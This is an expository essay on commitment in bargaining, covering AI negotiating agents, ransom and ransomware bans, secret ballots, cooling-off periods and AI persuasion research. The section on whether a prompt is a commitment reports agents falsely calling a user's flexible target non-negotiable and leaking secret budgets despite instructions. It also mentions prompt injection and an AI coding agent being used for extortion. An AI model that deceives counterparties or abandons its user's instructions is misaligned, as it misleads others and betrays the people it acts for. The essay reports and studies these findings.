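People don't always want a delegate, even a good one. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colors differently, so a good trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model:

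- An advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore.
- A coach commented on a move the player had proposed.
- A delegate made the move itself.

The players could also act without help on any turn. The advisor was the favorite of 44% of players, and the delegate was the favorite of only 19%. But only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains. In all three games, the model proposed better trades than people did, and players with an advisor or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions.

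The delegates' proposals improved the trades available to everyone instead of taking more from the other players. Players who weren't using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated, but the evidence that delegating benefited the person who did it was only suggestive. This result supports delegating to a better trader and has little to do with self-binding, since players could take back control on the next turn.

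Staying in touch with a delegate can also be valuable, although Schelling's messenger had a strong bargaining position because nobody could reach him. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games with eight language models. In some negotiations the agent had only written instructions, while in others it could consult a user, played by another model, who also had to approve the final deal.

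Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. They conceded in smaller steps and made five offers per negotiation instead of about three. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The user's guidance produced the gain, and about half of that guidance came from the conversation before the bargaining began.

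### Is a prompt a commitment?

An AI agent can tell the other side that its user won't pay more than $16,000, but the other side usually can't see the agent's prompt, so it has to decide whether to believe the claim. Pan and colleagues found that agents presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 2.9% of negotiations without a user and 17.4% of those with one. In one case, the user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was non-negotiable.

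False claims of a fixed limit barely improved the agents' results, and they make honest claims less believable. Suppose one agent in five really has a fixed limit and always states it. If 2.9% of the others falsely claim to have one, about 90% of claims are true. If 17.4% do, only 59% are true, which would not quite persuade the proposer who had to be about 60% sure that the delegate needed 60.

The other side may also be able to talk the agent out of its instructions. In tests summarized by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin in *Is agentic AI good at the art of the deal*, buyer agents revealed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions to keep them secret. Users with high budgets paid about 10% more for the same products, partly because their agents quickly accepted any price within the budget. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that agents do not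 always keep to their users' limits. A counterpart can also hide commands in its messages, hoping the agent will obey them, an attack called prompt injection.

A separate program can enforce a limit more reliably than a prompt can. If the payment system rejects anything above $16,000, the agent can't pay more, whatever the seller persuades it to say. Liang and Xu recommend automatic checks that a contract is profitable, at least for weaker models, and suggest that these checks might also serve as credible commitments. A check could do so only if the seller knew that it existed and that the buyer couldn't switch it off.

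A user who can still reach the agent can change its prompt in seconds, just as a board of directors that can meet at any time can change its negotiator's instructions. Showing the other side the agent's code or prompt only partly solves this problem. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that commitments based on inspecting code run into difficulty if the other side can't inspect all of it or if the owner can change it afterward. A buyer could give an independent company control of both the prompt and the payment limit until the talks end. That company would need a reputation for refusing changes, like the firms Schelling imagined that buy royalty contracts from bargainers and never renegotiate them.

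Ruling out renegotiation can matter even more between AI agents than between people. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied sales in which one side has to invest first, for example to adapt a product to a particular customer, and the other side can then demand better terms. A renegotiable option contract had encouraged investment in an experiment with people, but it did not protect the investment when two AI agents bargained. A suitably priced option that excluded renegotiation protected the investment in every game.

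## Do no-concessions policies protect against kidnappers and ransomware gangs?

A victim barred by law from paying a ransom is like a delegate whose employer has capped his spending. The victim can't pay even if it wants to, so an attacker who knows this and wants only money has no reason to attack. Governments have applied this reasoning to hostage-takers since the 1970s and, more recently, to ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock or steal data and demand payment. Evidence on whether refusal deters kidnappers is mixed, and hostages whose governments refuse to pay have been much more likely to die. Bans on paying ransomware gangs still cover only some of the victims who might pay.

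### How many victims have to refuse

Suppose an attack costs a ransomware gang $20,000 and the ransom is $200,000. The gang breaks even if one victim in ten pays. A victim that pays loses $300,000, which is the ransom plus $100,000 for cleanup. One that refuses loses $500,000 because it has to rebuild its systems. The table shows the results of 100 attacks.

| Victims who pay | Gang's profit | Victims' total losses |
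|---|---|---|
| 25% | $3 million | $45 million |
| 15% | $1 million | $47 million |
| 10% | $0 | $48 million |
| 8% | −$0.4 million, so it stops attacking | $0 |

If a campaign against paying cuts the share of victims who pay from 25% to 15%, attacks are still profitable, and ten more victims in every hundred refuse and lose an extra $200,000 each. Refusal makes the victims as a group worse off until the share who pay drops below 10%, when the attacks stop.

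In reality the change is less sudden, because some gangs have higher costs than others. If the ransom is $200,000, an attack brings in $50,000 on average when 25% of victims pay and $30,000 when 15% pay. That drop would make a gang whose attacks cost $40,000 give up, while one whose attacks cost $20,000 would carry on. Gangs can also raise their demands. If only 8% of victims pay, but they would pay $300,000 each, the second gang still earns $4,000 per attack after costs.

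### When attackers can tell who will pay

The table assumes that the gang can't tell in advance which victims will pay. Now suppose it can attack 100 of 1,000 organizations each year, and 250 of the 1,000 would pay.

| | Gang can't tell who will pay | Gang can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a payer is attacked | 10% | 40% |
| Chance that a refuser is attacked | 10% | 0% |
| Gang's profit | $3 million | $18 million |

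If one of the 250 payers secretly decides to refuse, the average income from an attack falls by $200, which protects everyone a little, the refuser no more than anyone else. If the gang can see who will refuse, it attacks someone else instead, so only the refuser is protected. If 100 of the payers openly commit to refusing, the other 150 each face a 67% chance of attack. The number of attacks falls only when fewer than 100 payers are left.

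A shift of this kind happened in Argentina in the 1970s. Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying kidnapping at the RAND Corporation in 1972 and later helped companies and families respond to ransom demands, describes it in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018). The Argentine government took a hard line with the first kidnappers, who then began targeting companies. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The kidnappings continued until the military regime destroyed the guerrilla groups in its "dirty war."

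### Why refusal is hard to keep up

A hospital under attack can save $200,000 by paying. Refusing makes later attacks slightly less profitable, but most of that benefit goes to other organizations. A government has more reason to refuse than a single victim because it expects to face many more kidnappers and can build a reputation, like the owner of the 20 shops. But it also has to consider a particular hostage, whose family may be on television, while nobody can name the people a refusal would save.

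Governments have therefore looked for ways to pay without seeming to. In 1970, Uruguayan guerrillas kidnapped Dan Mitrione, an American police adviser, and demanded the release of 150 prisoners. According to Jenkins, American officials considered paying a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information, but the guerrillas killed Mitrione ten days after seizing him.

The general American policy grew out of President Nixon's response to a single case in 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum. When a reporter asked about the group's demands, which included freeing Robert Kennedy's assassin, Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and within hours killed two Americans and a Belgian.

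In the 1980s the Reagan administration broke the no-concessions rule by secretly selling arms to Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some hostages came home, but kidnappers took others, which gave them more people to trade. The deal became public in 1986.

Even a government that keeps its word may not seem to. Jenkins notes that some terrorists have taken rescues and escapes for disguised deals. The American policy also has many exceptions that outsiders may not understand:

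- It doesn't stop families or employers from paying.
- It doesn't stop other governments from making concessions to free Americans.
- It allows exchanges of prisoners in wartime.

A kidnapper who has heard of the policy can therefore still reasonably expect to get something for an American.

Many kidnappers don't want a concession from the American government. Some want publicity or money from a company, and others want to use hostages as shields against bombing. Being unreachable, as the family is in Schelling's example, is no defense against a kidnapper who wants publicity, because he gains from the kidnapping even if nobody answers his demands.

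### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Early evidence from South America was mixed. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador. Guerrillas then seized other diplomats, and by the end of 1970 the ransom for an ambassador had risen to 70 prisoners. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, which refused to make concessions. By the mid-1970s they had declined in both countries, after both governments cracked down hard on the guerrillas. RAND's researchers concluded at the time that suppressing the groups had mattered more than policy on concessions.

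Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping. They compared three groups of countries and used a statistical model in which the rate of kidnappings can change at particular dates. Jenkins gives the share of cases in each group that ended in a concession.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
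|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries thought to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap, since the ten countries include France, Germany and other EU members as well as Canada and Switzerland. Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes in winning concessions led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978. They credit the United States and Britain with avoiding an 87% increase after 2001 by holding to their policy. In *Hostage taking* (2009), Brandt and Sandler had found that past concessions did more to generate new kidnappings than any other factor they studied.

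These estimates depend on a comparison with kidnappings that didn't happen. The United States and Britain also differed from the other countries in ways that could have affected the trend. Jenkins points out that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Even for citizens of the "no-concessions" countries, about one kidnapping in ten ended in a concession, sometimes from someone other than their own government.

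Other researchers have looked for signs that kidnappers choose victims by nationality, and have found few. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from a Washington research institute, covers 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest group was American (225), followed by Italians (148), French (143) and British (137). The report found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. According to Jenkins's summary, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 study for the military academy at West Point. In their view, kidnappers usually seize whoever is in the wrong place at the wrong time.

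Counts like these can't rule out deterrence, because they don't account for how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could reach. Kidnappers took about 1.6 times as many Americans as French people. If three times as many Americans as French people were working in dangerous places, each American was about half as likely to be taken as each French person. The counts also don't contradict Brandt and colleagues, who studied changes over time. Concessions could encourage kidnapping in general without making kidnappers more likely to choose victims by nationality.

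Jenkins thinks there is stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusing them deters it, though he says he is "on soft ground" here. Under the payment-share model, concessions can encourage kidnapping even if refusals don't deter it, because refusal by one or two countries may leave kidnapping profitable while large payments by others attract more kidnappers.

### What happens to the hostages

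The evidence on survival is much less divided. In New America's data, captors murdered 90 Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 were British. Jihadist groups freed 25% of their American hostages, 33% of their British hostages and 81% of those from the rest of the European Union.

The Islamic State's hostages in Syria provide the closest comparison, because the captors and the place were the same. The group released 14 of 16 continental Europeans, but none of the four Americans survived.

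Some of the difference probably has other causes. Jihadist groups were at war with the United States and had reasons other than money to kill Americans. PBS reported another explanation from Christopher Mellon, who led the New America study. He said that countries such as Germany and Spain, which make concessions, lack the military capacity to attempt rescues. Hostages were killed in 20% of attempts to rescue them from jihadists, so a country that prefers rescue to ransom puts its hostages at additional risk. The data also come mostly from public sources, which may miss hostages whose families quietly paid.

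Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Whether the no-concessions policy saves American lives depends partly on how much of this gap it causes. Suppose these groups take 100 Americans under the policy and kill 47. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the groups would have taken about 187 under a policy of making concessions. If concessions would have lowered the American death rate to 12%, the groups would have killed about 22 of those hostages. If concessions would have lowered it only to 30%, they would have killed about 56.

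The two policies lead to the same number of deaths at a death rate of 25%. Even then, paying ransoms would have meant 87 more people held captive and given the kidnappers money to spend. That money matters more to some groups than to others. Argentina's guerrillas could raise more than $1 million from one kidnapping, while Uruguay's needed about 30 bank robberies to raise as much. By contrast, New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* estimates that ransoms made up at most 4% of the Islamic State's income in 2014.

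### Italy's freeze on families' assets

In March 1991, Italy passed a law that made it much harder for victims' families to pay ransoms. It required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and the victim's close relatives, which had previously been up to individual magistrates, and it restricted kidnap insurance. In principle this is a strong commitment, because the family can't undo it and kidnappers can find out about it.

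Kidnapping almost disappeared from Italy in the 1990s, but the decline began well before the law. In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 511 kidnappings for ransom across Italy from 1974 to 1984, an average of 46 a year, and 102 from 1985 to 1994, about ten a year.

Several other things changed at about the same time. The drug trade offered the mafia more money at less risk, and the police became better at tracing kidnappers. The government abolished prison privileges for kidnappers who didn't cooperate. Police also killed four men at Luino who were about to carry out a kidnapping. Barbieri and Mete think ransoms were very probably still paid after 1991, some from secret state funds, and they call the law a weak explanation for the decline.

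One of their cases shows why families might also doubt the value of paying. Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella, a young man from Pavia, in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire (about €1 million today) that August, but the kidnappers called it a first installment and later demanded as much as five billion more. A magistrate froze the family's bank accounts and later used a supposed ransom delivery to ambush the gang. Casella freed himself after 743 days.

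Economists have taken a more favorable view of laws like Italy's. *Ransom Kidnapping* (Vannini, Detotto and McCannon, 2019) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may affect how long victims are held and how many die. The earlier *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) studied 134 victims who survived kidnappings in Sardinia between 1960 and 2010. The freeze had no significant effect on the length of captivity in the main model, but it made captivity significantly shorter in a model that allowed for a long-term trend toward longer kidnappings.

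That result rests on only about 17 victims taken after the law took effect. Their cases either ended within a few days or lasted about 200 days. This makes sense if some families paid before the authorities could act, while others had to collect the money slowly from friends. Detotto and colleagues acknowledge that families may not have reported the quickest cases. If so, the freeze hid some kidnappings instead of preventing them.

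Changes in punishment make it still harder to isolate the effect of the freeze. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) found that more Italian hostages died after the penalty for kidnapping went up, because kidnappers then had less to lose by also committing murder. The death rate fell when Italy later raised the penalty for killing a hostage.

### Bans on paying ransomware gangs

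In 2021, North Carolina became the first American state to pass a law banning ransomware payments by public bodies. The law bars state agencies, local governments and public schools from paying attackers or communicating with them. Florida followed in 2022 with a ban on payments by state agencies, counties and cities. In 2023, members of the International Counter Ransomware Initiative, an alliance of dozens of governments, declared that institutions under national government authority should not pay. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't cover private companies.

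It is hard to tell whether these measures have reduced attacks, because many attacks go unreported. A gang that searches the internet for weakly defended computers also may not know about North Carolina's law.

On December 3, 2026, the British government announced that it would go further and ban ransomware payments by the whole public sector and by critical infrastructure providers such as power stations and transport hubs. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026), medium and large organizations will also have to report attacks. The ban isn't law yet, but the government intends to include it in the forthcoming National Security Bill.

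The new plan places weaker requirements on victims outside the ban than earlier proposals did. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials once wanted victims to obtain a license before paying. A later version would have made them notify the government first, so it could block illegal payments. The new plan requires victims to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and to report again after 28 days, but they need to disclose a payment only after making it.

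The government will tell infrastructure providers privately whether the ban covers them, and for security reasons it won't publish a full list. When Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim may pay, a government spokesperson did not respond.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the ban covers a fifth of all potential victims, who used to pay as often as everyone else. If gangs can't tell who is covered, the share of victims who pay drops only from 25% to 20%, and an attack still earns $20,000 on average after costs. If gangs can tell, they have no financial reason to attack the covered organizations, but they can attack the others more often. A gang can easily recognize a hospital or a school, but it may not know that a particular software supplier counts as critical infrastructure.

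A gang may also learn who its victim is only after breaking in. Suppose it spends $15,000 of the $20,000 on getting access and $5,000 on the extortion itself. Once inside, it has only the $5,000 left to spend, so it gains by continuing if the chance of payment is above 2.5%. A ban that organizations sometimes break may therefore fail to protect a victim whose network the gang has already entered.

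Payment rates have fallen a long way without such bans, at least by one measure. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, reported that 85% of the victims it dealt with paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Victims who hire a specialist may be unusual, though. In a 2025 survey by the security company Sophos, about half of the organizations whose data had been encrypted said they had paid. The two companies count different groups of victims, and both sell services to victims. But both 2025 figures are well above the 10% at which attacks stop being profitable in the example.

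### Cheaper attacks and better-informed attackers

AI can change how much work an attack takes and what the attacker knows. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. The agent helped break into networks and analyzed stolen financial records to decide how much to demand. The same year, the security company EclecticIQ described a ransomware group, Global Group, that offered its partners an AI chatbot for negotiating with victims.

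If automation cuts the cost of an attack from $20,000 to $5,000, attacks are profitable as long as more than 2.5% of victims pay a $200,000 ransom. A campaign against paying would then have to persuade more than 97.5% of victims, instead of 90%, to make attacks unprofitable. An attacker who can read a small firm's accounts can also demand $50,000, which the firm can afford, instead of $200,000, which it would have to refuse.

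But a well-informed attacker is less of a problem for an organization that really can't or won't pay. Stolen files may show that a law forbids it to pay, or that it has good backups. If the attacker learns this before doing any damage, he is better off looking for another victim. An organization that only claims it won't pay isn't protected in this way if its files include an insurance policy that covers ransoms.

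### What makes refusal hold

To deter a victim who thinks only about money, a legal ban on ransoms must carry an expected penalty greater than what the victim saves by paying, which is $200,000 in the example. If the authorities discover half of all secret payments, the penalty must be above $400,000. If reporting rules raise the discovery rate to 80%, a penalty just above $250,000 is enough. These penalties fall on people who are already victims of a crime. Jenkins warns that outlawing ransoms may drive negotiations underground, and that many people would find it repugnant to prosecute a family for trying to save a relative.

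Making refusal cheaper avoids this problem. Suppose good backups reduce the cost of rebuilding, so that a victim who refuses loses $250,000 instead of $500,000. Refusing then costs less than paying, and the victim needs no commitment. Insurance can also help if it pays for recovery but not for ransoms, whereas a policy that covers only the ransom gives the victim a reason to pay. Public money can lower the cost of refusal too, and the British government plans to spend £90 million on helping small and medium-sized businesses defend themselves and recover from attacks.

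Backups don't help against a threat to publish stolen data. After a gang attacked the British Library in October 2023, the library neither paid nor negotiated, and the gang released about 600 gigabytes of stolen files. Many of the library's services were unavailable for months. In its report on the attack, the library warned other gangs that British policy was not to pay. A warning like this helps only if gangs see it before they choose their next victim.

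When many victims still pay, arrests can deter criminals even though other victims' refusal to pay cannot. Jenkins points out that American families routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are rare in the United States because kidnappers usually go to prison. Suppose a crime costs a criminal $20,000 to commit, and he would give up $1 million to avoid prison. A 20% chance of being caught raises his expected cost to $220,000, so a $200,000 ransom would not make the crime worthwhile even if every victim paid.

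Most ransomware gangs that attack Britain are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office, so British police can seldom arrest their members. Where arrests are unlikely, refusal has to cover nearly everyone who might pay. Exceptions for the most desperate victims are especially risky. If a ban let hospitals pay when patients' lives were in danger, it would spare some patients in the short run, but gangs would learn which organizations to attack and how much harm to threaten.

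## Do unwaivable rights and cooling-off periods protect people from persuasion?

A ban on ransoms protects victims by taking away their power to pay. The law can also take away a person's power to give up a right, so that nobody gains by buying it or pressuring its holder to give it up. The compulsory secret ballot has worked this way for more than a century. Cooling-off periods, which give a buyer a few days to cancel a signed contract, are weaker because the seller can't make the buyer give up the right to cancel but still gains if the buyer never uses it.

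### A vote that nobody can sell

Suppose a candidate would pay $50 for a vote that a voter would sell for $20. They can make a deal if the candidate's agent can watch the voter mark his ballot. A landlord who can watch his tenants vote can threaten to evict those who vote against his wishes. Under a secret ballot, the voter can take the money and vote as he likes, and the landlord can't tell whom to evict, so the candidate has little reason to pay and the landlord has little reason to threaten.

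Ballot secrecy has to be compulsory, so that a voter can't prove how he voted even if he wants to. If voters could choose to show their ballots, a landlord could demand to see them and treat anyone who refused as an opponent.

A teenager in Minnesota once offered his vote on eBay for at least $10, and nobody bid. The economist Steven Levitt thought this was because a single vote almost never decides a presidential election. Benlog's *Understanding the Freakonomics of the Secret Ballot* (2008) offers a simpler explanation, that the seller could not have proved how he voted.

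The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, and most American states followed in the years after 1888. Before that, American parties printed their own ballots, often in distinctive colors, so bystanders could see which one a voter was carrying. According to the economist Jac Heckelman, the secret ballot eliminated direct vote buying but gave incumbents an advantage. He estimated in 1995 that it also lowered turnout in elections for governor by about seven percentage points, which would make sense if some people had been voting only for the money.

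Chile adopted an official secret ballot in 1958. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson found that right-wing parties, which landowners favored, lost more support afterward in areas where more voters lived and worked on large estates.

Vote buyers also adapted. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser studied newspaper reports from rural New York and found that after the reform, parties turned to paying their opponents' supporters to stay home. Parties could still check whether someone had turned up, even though they could no longer see how he had voted.

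The secret ballot does nothing to stop persuasion. Bribes and threats depend on proof of how someone voted, but a voter who has been persuaded will vote the new way without anyone watching. Some philosophers think voters should have to answer to others for their choices. *Unveiling the Vote* argues that there is a case for ending the secret ballot if this would not bring back the problems secrecy prevents.

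### Why the law forbids some bargains

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, gave lawyers a standard way to classify such rights. They distinguish three ways the law can protect what someone is entitled to:

- Under a property rule, others can take it only by paying a price the owner accepts.
- Under a liability rule, others can take or destroy it if they pay a price set by the state, as when a government buys land for a road.
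- Under a rule of inalienability, the owner may not sell it, at least in some circumstances, even to a willing buyer.

Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for forbidding a sale. The sale may harm third parties, as selling a vote harms other voters. People may also want to protect themselves from later temptation, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Calabresi and Melamed call this "self paternalism" and don't consider it true paternalism, because the person chooses the restriction. In true paternalism, other people decide that someone would choose badly. They accept that in such cases "a person may be better off if he is prohibited from bargaining."

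Even someone with perfect judgment can benefit from a ban, as the ballot shows. A tenant who keeps his home by voting as his landlord demands may be making the best choice available. The ban helps him because it removes the landlord's reason to threaten him.

In *Paternalism and the Law of Contracts* (1983), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued that no single reason explains all the limits on what people may agree to. He thought efficiency or fairness could justify rules against disclaiming certain warranties, while the ban on selling oneself into slavery protects the integrity and self-respect of someone who later regrets the bargain. He justified cooling-off periods as protection for people whose judgment is temporarily impaired when they sign.

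### Deals that an unwaivable right prevents

The main objection to these rules is that they also block bargains people want for good reasons. Suppose a homeowner with a leaking roof signs a repair contract on Monday. If he can cancel until Thursday, the roofer may refuse to start before then. The homeowner would happily give up his right to cancel to get the roof fixed sooner.

If a buyer could waive his right to cancel by signing a form, a salesman who had talked him into buying an unnecessary roof could talk him into signing the form too. The American rule on door-to-door sales therefore allows a waiver only in a real emergency. The buyer must have contacted the seller first and must describe the emergency in his own handwriting.

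Unwaivable rights can also raise prices. Calabresi and Melamed note that when the law stops sellers from disclaiming liability for defective products, people injured by defects gain, while everyone else pays more. This cost seems small for cooling-off periods. In a 2010 survey reported in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern 2014), more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered the question said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing.

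### A second decision without the salesman

England passed a cooling-off law for installment purchases in 1964, after an official report admitted that the idea was "novel and not inherently attractive." Michigan followed in 1965. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then adopted a national rule that gives buyers three business days to cancel most door-to-door sales.

At the FTC's hearings in 1971, Senator Frank Moss said the cooling-off rule was supposed to remove sellers' incentive to rush buyers into signing, because a purchase would have to make sense to the buyer after he had thought it over.

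A cooling-off period deters high-pressure selling only if enough buyers would cancel. Suppose a saleswoman visits 100 homes. Pressing hard takes extra time worth $1,000 and wins 20 extra sales at a profit of $100 each, so she comes out $1,000 ahead. With a cooling-off period, each cancellation costs her that $100 and another $50 in paperwork. High pressure then pays only if fewer than a third of those 20 buyers cancel.

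A buyer cancels only if the saleswoman's influence fades in time, he remembers his right to cancel, and he bothers to use it. If 80% of the 20 buyers regret the purchase in time, half of those remember the right, and half of those use it, only 20% cancel, and high pressure still earns the saleswoman $400. If cancelling were so easy that everyone who regretted the purchase and remembered the right used it, 40% would cancel and she would lose $200.

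### How often buyers cancel

Sovern's assistants called 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, and 200 agreed to answer questions. Of the 155 that gave customers written notice of a right to cancel, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% of buyers did.

Earlier studies had similar results. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers for the FTC, none of those who had made a purchase covered by the rule had used it to cancel. In another FTC survey that year, executives of direct-selling companies reported that buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days.

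Low use could mean that the rule works perfectly, so sellers no longer press people into bad purchases and hardly anyone needs to cancel, or that it does no good. Sovern raised both possibilities in Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024). At the FTC's hearings, officials from several states with cooling-off laws described a sharp drop in complaints. But in Michigan, only 7 of 68 people who complained about door-to-door sales had tried to cancel within three days.

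Sovern's survey offers some evidence that some buyers don't cancel because they don't know they can. Of the sellers who gave only written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also told customers about the right. One seller who didn't mention it said that doing so might "induce a cancellation." If every buyer had been happy with the purchase, a reminder should have made no difference. But sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

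In the 1981 consumer survey, 82% of buyers said their purchase arrived after the three-day cooling-off period had ended. These buyers could use the three days to recover from the sales pitch, but not to find out whether the product worked.

### Why people keep what they would not buy again

Signing a contract can change what a person wants. In one experiment that Sovern describes, researchers randomly gave each person a mug or a candy bar, then offered to trade it for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had. This is the endowment effect, the tendency of people to value something more once they own it. Another experiment found a similar effect when people held only a coupon. Buyers may therefore grow attached to a purchase before it arrives, and people tend to underestimate how attached they will become.

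A right to cancel can help the seller, because a buyer who thinks he can back out later has less reason to think carefully before signing. *The unintended consequence of doorstep consumer protection* warns that buyers may treat an unexpected right to withdraw as a favor and give something in return, and may then stick to the purchase to stay consistent. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), which tested whether training in how AI works helps people resist persuasion, one participant accepted an AI's request for money because the AI said he could get a refund.

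One remedy is to make the sale lapse unless the buyer confirms it, so that inertia works against the seller. The National Consumer Law Center proposed this in 1970 for sales made away from the seller's premises. Research at Deakin University in Australia, reported in Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don’t work*, suggests that confirmation could make a difference. People with a cooling-off period didn't change their minds, even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in.

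If cooling-off periods do so little, their survival needs another explanation. Atwell (2015), in *Cooling off periods in franchise contracts*, argues that they have lasted because supporters gradually changed how they justified them, from traditional consumer protection to correcting biases in people's decisions.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The American cooling-off rule is still designed around in-person sales. It covers door-to-door sales above $25 and sales at places such as trade shows, according to FindLaw. It doesn't cover purchases made entirely online or by phone, so someone persuaded by a chatbot to buy a course online has no federal right to cancel within three days.

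The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, by phone or at the door, and they can't waive this right. Sellers often hid it behind confusing forms, according to K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026). Since June 19, 2026, online sellers have had to provide a withdrawal function on the website or app where the customer made the contract. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* says the aim is to make withdrawing as easy as buying. The function must be labeled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and Mondaq's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts* adds that it must stay available for the whole withdrawal period.

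The button makes cancelling easier and may remind buyers that they can do it. It can't make a persuader's influence fade within 14 days.

### How strongly AI persuades

In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 900 people took part in short debates with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents had personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The main result, as summarized in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), was that GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had such details. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than for a human opponent without them. These figures describe the same advantage, since a 64.4% chance means odds of about 1.81 to 1.

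That comparison combines the effect of using AI with the effect of having personal data. A much larger study separated them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The study's main results were as follows:

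- Giving the model personal data added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of using the data added more than 1 point.
- Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.
- A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written.
- The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A persuader therefore doesn't need to know much about someone to change their mind, so keeping personal data private gives people limited protection, at least in political arguments with strangers. Data may matter more in a longer relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalization made users more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool.

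In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with people who persuade professionally or in competitions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's views, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic.

| Persuader | Average shift in attitude |
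|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practicing against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 12.9 points |

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as a debater, it did no better than the debaters who had practiced against it. People also had trouble telling its true claims from its false ones.

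The same study tested whether AI could get people to give away real money. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

### How much remains after the waiting period

Cooling-off periods depend on influence wearing off. Both studies by Hackenburg and his colleagues contacted participants again later.

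| Persuader and outcome | Time since conversation | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, political attitudes | 1 month | 36% to 42% of the effect |
| Several AI models, political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Human persuaders, political attitudes | 5 to 10 months | 0.4 of 7.3 points, not a detectable effect |
| AI, a new decision about donating | about 4.5 months | No detectable effect |

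Neither study measured attitudes after three or 14 days, but the one-month result gives a rough range. If 40% of the effect remained after a month and it had faded at a constant rate, about 91% would have remained after three days and 65% after two weeks. The later results suggest that influence fades fastest at first, so the true figures are probably lower, though they should still be above the 40% that remained after a month. Much of the persuasion would therefore remain after either waiting period.

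A purchase may differ from a political opinion, and a barely persuaded buyer might change his mind if the effect of the persuasion fades slightly. The donation experiment also shows why some delay can be useful. The AI's influence had disappeared within five months, but the money had already gone to the charity.

### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

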